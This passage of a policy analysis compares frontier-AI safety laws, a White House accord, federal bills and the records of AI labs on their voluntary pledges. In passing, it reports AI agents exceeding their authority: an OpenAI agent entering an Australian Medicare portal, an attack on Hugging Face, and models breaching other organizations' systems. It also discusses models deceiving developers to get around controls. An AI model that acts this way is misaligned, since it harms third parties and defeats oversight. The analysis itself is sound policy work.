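| Law | Who has the main duties | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
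| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, also above $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 |

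The EU could fine a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or about 26 minutes of that lab's revenue. Several violations would add up, and a court case would be embarrassing, but a $1 million fine won't persuade a company to delay a valuable model.

### How much of Altman's program the law requires

| Measure | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
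|---|---|---|
| Safety case before a training run | Not required | Partly: signatories assess risk during development, but file their full justification around release |
| Monitoring during training | Only if the lab's own framework promises it | Partly: signatories must keep assessing risk throughout a model's life |
| Outside evaluators | Not required, but the lab must disclose how far it used them | Partly: the code calls for outside testing, with exceptions, but not for embedded evaluators |
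| Incident reports | Required for the gravest incidents | Required for serious incidents |

Neither California nor the EU requires a lab to write a safety case before a large RL run. California's law mainly covers two later decisions, whether to release a model and whether to use it extensively inside the company. The EU code comes closer, because signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, though they set their own criteria. The EU's AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful that the Act covers a model the lab never releases.

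In August, OpenAI backed California's SB 53 and asked the state to extend it to cover monitoring of models during development, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The law covers incident reporting better than the other measures, but it still sets high thresholds. California requires a report when a lab loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured. It also requires one when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it met the second description. The EU code fits such an attack better because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches connected with a model.

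Lehane wants a different trigger. He wrote that a developer should have to notify the victim promptly in writing when a model gets past another organization's security during development and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. This would inform the people who most need to know, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. It does not clearly protect employees who tell an outside evaluator, so staff may be unsure what they can say to evaluators their own lab has invited in.

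### The four California bills OpenAI endorsed

On September 9, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, which had passed the legislature and were going to Newsom. Two of them concern outside evaluators. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet requirements on independence, transparency and accountability.

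As Lehane describes them, these two bills regulate evaluators but don't require frontier labs to let them in. They could still help with conflicts of interest like Accenture's at Anthropic. OpenAI would prefer that Congress require independent assessments, so that every state has the same rules on assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information.

The other two bills have less to do with Altman's post. SB 1119 would require age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use. AB 1864 would require companies that make DNA to order, and makers of desktop DNA synthesis machines, to follow federal screening standards. Screening is a safeguard outside the AI labs, because someone who got dangerous instructions from a model would still need the material.

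Lehane admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the four, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. As he describes them, none of the four would require a safety case before training.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, two weeks after Altman's post. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the text fills only two pages, one of them for signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

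- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

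The first layer goes further than SB 53, because it covers monitoring during training whether or not a lab's own framework mentions it. The fourth layer is also sensible, since an audit achieves little if the executives who receive it can ignore it. But the accord has no equivalent of a safety case, and a yearly audit of the controls could satisfy the third layer.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so no regulator can fine a company for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

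Existing laws could indirectly enforce parts of it. Federal consumer law prohibits deceptive claims, so the FTC could act against a company that falsely told its customers it had passed an audit. Without waiting for Congress, any signatory could also copy the four layers into the safety framework it publishes in California, and SB 53 would then require it to comply with them.

The accord had no dates at first, but on December 3 the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals in the accord. By December 31, each company must set up its internal team and hire an external auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that control standards and board reviews follow in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the agreement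 a "nonbinding accord", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that a company will face no penalty for missing a date.

Deadlines are an improvement, because anyone can ask on January 1 which companies have hired an auditor. But the December deadline applies only to the hiring, so a company could sign a contract on December 31 and learn nothing about its controls until spring.

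### What a statute adds to a promise

OpenAI agrees that promises are not enough. Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

A statute can bind companies that would never volunteer. Six companies signed the accord, and a seventh that trained a dangerous model would have no obligations under it. SB 53 covers any developer above its thresholds, whether or not its chief executive takes AI safety seriously. That coverage also helps cautious labs, which fear losing their lead to a careless rival.

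A statute can also make it expensive to break a rule, but only if the penalty is large and somebody checks for compliance. California's fines are too small to deter labs much on their own. An order to keep a model off the market would be a much stronger deterrent, because a delay might cost a lab hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

Laws are also more durable than promises. A new chief executive can quickly drop a predecessor's policy, and so can a president. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits Trump with eliminating the Biden administration's AI policies as soon as he returned to office. Trump's successor could abandon the accord just as quickly. Legislators can repeal a statute too, but they have to do it in public and win a vote.

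One advantage of promises is that a lab can adopt them immediately and improve them every month. Amodei also argues that good practices spread without a law. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practices. This is plausible for a small step, like publishing a safety test. It's much less plausible for a long delay in releasing a model, because a rival that loses a few recruits to a more careful lab may gain far more by releasing its own model first.

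### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that federal legislation include at least five elements. Mandatory risk assessments would build on duties that already exist in California. Tests and audits would add outside scrutiny of a lab's claims. Every lab would have to host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do voluntarily with METR. The law would also guard against full recursive self-improvement by requiring labs to wait before using a new model to develop better ones.

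The fifth principle, pacing frontier AI as a whole, is the most ambitious because it would make the rate of progress a matter of public policy. No law in force limits that rate. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei has also proposed a regulator, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block or reverse the release of models that fail its public safety standard.

Mowshowitz strongly agrees with two conditions that Amodei attaches to any federal law. States should remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complies with the law should still be liable if it causes harm through lack of reasonable care. The second condition is important because regulators will always miss some dangers, and a lab would have little reason to fix those if obeying the rules protected it from lawsuits. Liability alone would not be enough, since a court can award damages only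 after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a true catastrophe.

Altman's views on what the law should prevent seem less strict than Amodei's. In a Politico podcast in early October, he said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, but not catastrophic risks. SB 53 makes roughly the same distinction, leaving scams and minor hacks to other laws. But an incident like the one at Hugging Face may look like an ordinary harm and still be a warning of a catastrophe.

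### Federal bills and the dispute over preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws with a federal law on the same subject. Companies often favor preemption because it lets them follow one set of rules instead of fifty. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to protect AI companies from differing state laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The administration has to challenge state laws in court or persuade Congress to override them.

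During 2026, the leading federal proposals moved away from broad preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In July, they introduced a revised proposal, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would override state law only on the catastrophic risks it addresses, and leave states free to legislate on matters such as child safety and privacy.

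By December there were three serious frontier safety bills, and none preempted stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who checks the models | Distinctive feature |
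|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer (D), Jacobs (D) and Maloy (R) | Government evaluators embedded in the labs | Could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | Independent organizations | Requires approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan (D) | Independent organizations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

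The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles and would turn much of Altman's program into law. Government evaluators would test a model before a lab deployed it, even internally. CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, could require companies to set and obey limits on capability growth or on the resources used to develop models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

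Rep. Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Trump said nearly the opposite about the accord.

The bill's weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 22-fold in that time:

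2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 22.6

Some delay is unavoidable because a regulator needs time to hire experts and write standards. But even if Congress passed the bill in its first weeks back in January, labs would have to rely on voluntary safeguards until at least the middle of 2028.

That is unlikely. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won the November midterms and will control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which improves the bills' chances because most of their sponsors are Democrats. But Trump can veto a bill, Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him, and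 the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some people suspect that AI companies that ask for regulation want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford. Sacks made this accusation in September, when he dared the labs to slow down on their own. Technology journalist Brian Merchant had criticized the labs' warnings on different grounds in a 2023 *Los Angeles Times* column, arguing that a company that calls its product terrifyingly powerful is also advertising it.

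The economic part of the argument is sound. Suppose that audits, lawyers and paperwork cost every regulated lab $10 million a year. A lab with revenue of $600 million would spend 1.7% of it on compliance, more than 30 times the 0.05% that a lab with revenue of $20 billion would spend. Large labs can also lend officials their experts, and a regulator that learns about AI mainly from OpenAI may come to share OpenAI's views.

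The usual reply is that the duties would fall on very few companies. Lehane wants them to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, not to startups or to researchers far from the frontier. SB 53 limits its duties in this way with a revenue threshold, and the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, varied its requirements by developer size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

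This reply is convincing for startups. A company with 20 employees and a modest model has almost no duties under these laws, so OpenAI can hardly be using them to crush it. The reply is weaker for a company about to become a real competitor, which would cross the threshold just when it needed its money to catch up. A licensing system like the MONITOR Act's could also keep that company's first major model off the market for months. Legislators could reduce these problems by phasing in the duties and setting deadlines for the regulator's decisions.

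A size threshold also doesn't prevent large labs from weakening the rules that apply to them, so what a lab asks for matters. OpenAI's proposal to notify victims of its models' intrusions would have been awkward for OpenAI, which had just caused such an incident. The federal rules it prefers for assessors could produce better standards, but would also spare it from dealing with several states.

Even if a lab's motives are selfish, the law it supports may be a good one. Seat belt rules would save lives even if a seat belt manufacturer had lobbied for them. And the large labs have more influence without legislation. Under the White House accord, the six signatories hire their own auditors and meet regularly to set the standards.

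## Judging whether labs keep voluntary promises

Until Congress passes a law, most of what Altman called for in September depends on labs keeping their word. AI companies have made formal safety promises since 2023, long enough for researchers to check whether they keep them. The companies have often kept promises that were easy to keep, such as testing a model or publishing a policy, but their record is much worse on promises to limit what they do.

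### Four questions to ask about a pledge

A pledge is worth more if it is specific, has a deadline, can be checked by outsiders, and has consequences for the company if broken. If a pledge is specific, the company's supporters and critics will agree on whether it was kept. Without a deadline, a company can delay for years while saying it still intends to act. If outsiders cannot check, they have to trust the company, so the pledge adds little. If breaking the pledge has no consequences, the company will probably keep it only while that suits its plans.

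OpenAI's September guidelines contain a good example of a vague promise. They treat full safety cases as a goal, but OpenAI gives no date for reaching it, so the company could work towards it for ten years without breaking its word. OpenAI also gives no date for finishing the framework it is writing to codify its practices. Outsiders cannot read the documents to check its progress, and OpenAI loses nothing if it never reaches the goal.

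OpenAI made a much more precise promise in October 2025. It wanted to restructure and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, so it agreed that within a year the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would add one director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that is very critical of the company, acknowledges that this met the requirement about six weeks early. Anyone could check the appointment, and missing the deadline would have caused trouble with a state attorney general while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

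That promise worked partly because it was barely voluntary. It also set a clear minimum for OpenAI to meet. The campaigners complain that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are now independent of the company's board, but OpenAI never promised more than that.

Many pledges pass only some parts of the test. For example, Hashim and colleagues report a White House deadline of December 31 for hiring auditors. It is specific, dated and checkable, but a lab can miss it with few consequences.

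### How companies scored on earlier pledges

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing models and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in the companies' own public statements up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 (83.3%). The average was 53.3%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13.3%.

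The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The body of the paper gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.) Even OpenAI got no credit for empowering its trust and safety teams.

These results are now dated, and they were rough even at the time. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it scored zero on that question. Scoring was generous on other questions, and companies that make no audio or video tools automatically passed most of those on watermarking. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, so small differences between companies mean little. The study also cannot show that the pledges changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the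 models.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, they agreed to release details of their danger thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The promise was specific and had a deadline, so anyone could check whether it was kept. Twelve of the 20 companies have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung published documents that fall short of a full framework, which is probably why *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures instead of six.

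In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. A company could raise its score to 54% by copying the best practice among its peers on every criterion.

The frameworks lost many points for phrases like "may consider", which companies often use when they discuss pausing development. The researchers scored only what the companies wrote, and compared it with a demanding ideal, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its promises. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. The researchers' own organization, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

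The Future of Life Institute published the most recent of these assessments, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI had received a C+ the previous winter. No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which concerns keeping control of very powerful AI.

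Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk and that several panelists share its worries. Another panel might well have given different grades. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards.

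| Study | What it scored | Evidence | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies on the White House commitments | Company statements to December 2024 | Average 53.3%; OpenAI 83.3% | Misses anything a company did not publish |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks that followed the Seoul summit | The text of the frameworks | Median 18%; OpenAI 33% | Scores wording, not conduct |
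| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies | Public material and a survey, to June 3, 2026 | Best grade C+; OpenAI C | Depends on the panel's judgment |

The panel's most important finding, which depends little on its grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version, and the panel urged it to reverse that version's retreat on pausing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

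A lab that learns something about its safeguards should update its policy, so frequent revision isn't necessarily bad. But a promise has little force if the lab can rewrite it shortly before keeping it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues want companies to list and justify each change, so that readers can tell whether it corrects the policy or weakens it.

Labs can also do more than their pledges suggest. OpenAI had weakened its promise to pause training, but in August it paused some training after an embarrassing attack and an alarming test result. The panel had stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the pause.

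### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

The promise was less precise than its 20% figure suggests. OpenAI had not published how much computing power it had secured, so outsiders could not calculate the promised amount. The promise also covered only computing power secured "to date", so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and had ten times as much two years later, the team's 20 units would be only 2% of the total, even if OpenAI delivered all of them.

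OpenAI apparently didn't give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received close to the promised 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. His anonymous sources also said that nobody had settled a schedule, so OpenAI could have provided 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both resigned that month, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

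That summer Altman restated the promise, saying OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This version is easier to keep, because a company can count many things as safety, including filters that any commercial product would need. At the time, OpenAI published no figures that outsiders could use to check either version.

A similar dispute arose in 2026 about the team that assesses catastrophic risks under the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because a company can move a team's people elsewhere and still keep its name or continue its work.

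### The clause about less careful rivals

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. When OpenAI announced the framework in April 2025, it wrote that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line.

The full clause is narrower than the announcement. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then lower its requirements only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly discloses that it is doing so. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to back this up. Public disclosure is the most useful of these conditions because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI used the clause.

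A reasonable argument for such a clause is that OpenAI protects fewer people by withholding a model that helps criminals break into banks if a rival has already released a similar one. However, the clause ties OpenAI's standards to those of its least careful competitor. If every lab adopted it and stayed only slightly safer than the worst, one reckless company could lower standards across the industry. Outsiders would also struggle to measure how far OpenAI had lowered its standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an internet forum, calls the requirements for models with "High" capability "super vague" to begin with.

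The clause still appears to be in force. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on August 18 that a new version of the framework was on the way. But when OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" on September 1, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version, and OpenAI does not seem to have replaced that version by early December.

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra seems to have reached that level before the update. OpenAI said only that it expected to make the update, so it did not strictly break a promise, but a reader who had relied on the statement would have been disappointed.

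### Incident disclosure in 2026

Whether a lab reports its accidents is especially hard to check, because outsiders often learn of an accident only from the lab that had it. OpenAI was fairly open about its agents' misbehavior. By October 16, it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

One case shows the weakness of letting a company decide when to disclose an incident. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

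A gap of about three months could mean that OpenAI was slow to notice the breach, a failure of monitoring, or that it noticed early and waited to tell the Australians, a failure of candor. A company that publishes the date of an incident should therefore also publish when it discovered the incident and when it told the victim. In September, OpenAI was urging legislators to require prompt written notice to victims, but its own guidelines that month called for notice "as soon as possible", which sets no deadline to judge it by.

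The number of published cases is a poor measure of safety. If one lab has 20 incidents and catches and publishes 19, while another has 40 but catches and publishes only two, the first looks almost ten times as dangerous despite having half as many incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic disclosed four incidents in September in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Comparing OpenAI's 19 cases with Anthropic's four doesn't show that OpenAI's models are five times as likely to misbehave, since the companies counted different things and may have searched with different care.

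If the public punishes whichever lab reports most, labs will learn to report less. A common rule would help by requiring every lab to report the same kinds of events within the same time limit. The Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took a first step in October by asking one of its members, Emil Michael, to establish ways of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). An independent party, such as an embedded evaluator, would still have to compare the reports with the labs' own records to find what was missing.

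### Why each lab has a reason to race

Labs break or soften their promises partly because keeping them can put them at a disadvantage when rivals don't do the same. Game theorists illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to race. The numbers below are invented scores for how well each lab does, with Lab A's score first.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B races |
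|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for racing. Lab B faces the same payoffs, so each lab does better by racing whatever the other does. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. A sincere promise doesn't solve the problem, because each lab still gains by breaking it.

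Verification can make being careful the better choice if inspectors catch racing labs often enough and those labs lose enough when caught. Suppose inspectors catch a racing lab half the time, and a lab that is caught loses 3 points through fines, lost customers or a delayed release. Racing then loses a lab 1.5 points on average. Against a careful rival, racing brings 2.5 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 for being careful. Against a racing rival, it brings −0.5, which is less than the 0 for being careful. Both labs now do best by being careful. But if inspectors catch only one racing lab in five, the average loss falls to 0.6 points, and racing is again the better choice for both.

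Repeated dealings can also help, even without a fine. Suppose the labs play the game repeatedly, and each is careful until the other races, after which both race forever. If there is always a 50% chance of another round, a lab can expect one more round on average. It gets 6 in total by staying careful (3 now and 3 later) and 5 by racing (4 now and 1 later), so it does better by staying careful. If the chance of another round is only 20%, a lab can expect just a quarter of a round more, and racing is better, with a total of 4.25 against 3.75. The two choices give equal totals when the chance of another round is one in three.

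This result implies that voluntary restraint among AI labs depends on two conditions. First, cheating must come to light quickly. If a lab can race for two rounds before its rival notices, racing earns an average of 6.5 points in the 50% example, compared with 6 for being careful, so slow disclosure weakens restraint. Second, labs must expect to keep competing. A lab that thinks the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement will win permanently has little reason to care what its rivals do in the next round.

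*Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, found that the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities, since a team that sees it is slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. Evidence of a rival's safeguards is reassuring, but evidence of its progress may push a lab to go faster, which is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's and Anthropic's new habit of publishing pretraining loss.

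In the model, racing is merely unprofitable when both labs do it, which leaves out the risk of disaster. Suppose a lab's executives believe that their own racing adds a 10% chance of a disaster they would score at −20. That takes 2 points off racing and makes being careful the best choice whatever the rival does. Altman has called a 10% risk of catastrophe unacceptable. If he and his competitors all believe that racing creates such a risk, and count the harm to everyone, they should slow down without waiting for one another. They haven't slowed by much, which suggests that they think the risk is smaller, or that a rival would cause the disaster anyway.

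### Trump, China and investors

Trump dismisses a broad slowdown on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China. This treats China as a second lab that will race whatever America does. If that is right, and nobody can verify Chinese restraint, America gets its worst outcome by being careful while China races. But the argument supports Amodei's proposal, a slowdown that uses up only part of America's lead, at least as well as it supports no slowdown.

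China's government has expressed concern about AI safety rather than simply endorsing a race. On November 3, its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). Later that month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements suggest that Chinese officials might be willing to talk. But we should judge them by the same four questions as an American lab's pledge, and by that test they are vague and officials gave up little by making them.

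Chinese companies have done poorly on disclosure so far. None of the three Chinese firms that made the Seoul commitments had published a framework, but neither had some companies from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. DeepSeek failed the AI Safety Index, and Alibaba and Z.ai each got a D−. Their low marks partly reflect how little they publish, and the panel noted that Chinese labs tend to leave safety policy to the government.

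Investors add to the pressure against slowing down. AI-linked shares fell on Monday, September 14, the first day of trading after Amodei called for a slowdown. The fall may have had other causes, and Anthropic's own shares rose in November when it announced actual delays. Still, a fall like that shows executives that calling for restraint may cost their shareholders money. The pressure is likely to grow as OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, because listed companies have to explain disappointing results every quarter.

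### Two industries that regulated themselves

Other industries have promised to police themselves after a disaster, with very different results. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. INPO sent teams of experienced engineers to each plant every year or two and gave the plant a grade. The companies' chief executives discussed the grades together in private.

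Safety improved a great deal. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO was not the only cause, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. The inspectors also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

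The main American chemical trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care in 1988, after a gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbors. For more than a decade, the association did not require outside inspections and expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used official data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's self-regulation program with other chemical companies. Members were improving more slowly than non-members. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for differences between the companies that joined and those that did not, and found that membership *raised* a plant's pollution, weighted by how toxic it was, by about 16% compared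 with similar plants.

More encouragingly, the same two economists found that membership reduced accidents by roughly 70%. One likely reason is that companies had their own incentive to follow the codes on accidents, since an explosion destroys their property and injures their workers, while pollution mostly harms people outside the plant.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care, to about 2000 | Frontier labs, December 2026 |
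|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US operator | More than 100 chemical companies | A handful of labs, not all taking part |
| Competition | Little, since most utilities had local monopolies | Strong | Very strong |
| Inspection | Regular visits by expert peers | Mostly self-assessment | Evaluators whom the labs invite |
| Cost of failing | Criticism from fellow executives, higher insurance costs, and a regulator that could close the plant | Little | Bad publicity, and fines for breaking some state and EU rules |
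| Who bears the harm | Everyone, including the rest of the industry | Mostly neighbors, in the case of pollution | Often outsiders, such as Hugging Face |

Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after the main reason INPO worked. Nuclear operators believed that one more serious accident anywhere would turn the public against every nuclear plant in the country, so careful companies had a strong interest in correcting careless ones. Because the companies hardly competed for customers, they could also share their mistakes without losing business.

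Peer pressure in the nuclear industry still needed the backing of a regulator. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry group, criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its problems fixed. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the management of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives soon left.

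The frontier labs resemble the nuclear operators in that they are few, their engineers understand one another's work, and a catastrophe at one could bring severe restrictions on all. But they compete much harder than the utilities did, and no American regulator has a clear legal power to stop a dangerous training run, so a lab that ignored its peers in 2026 would not face a closure like Peach Bottom's.

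INPO's methods also don't quite suit Altman's aim of giving the public grounds for confidence. INPO kept its plant reports confidential so that engineers would speak frankly, and the public relied on the NRC to check the plants independently. If labs copied INPO's confidential reviews without a public regulator, they might become safer, but outsiders would have little way of knowing.
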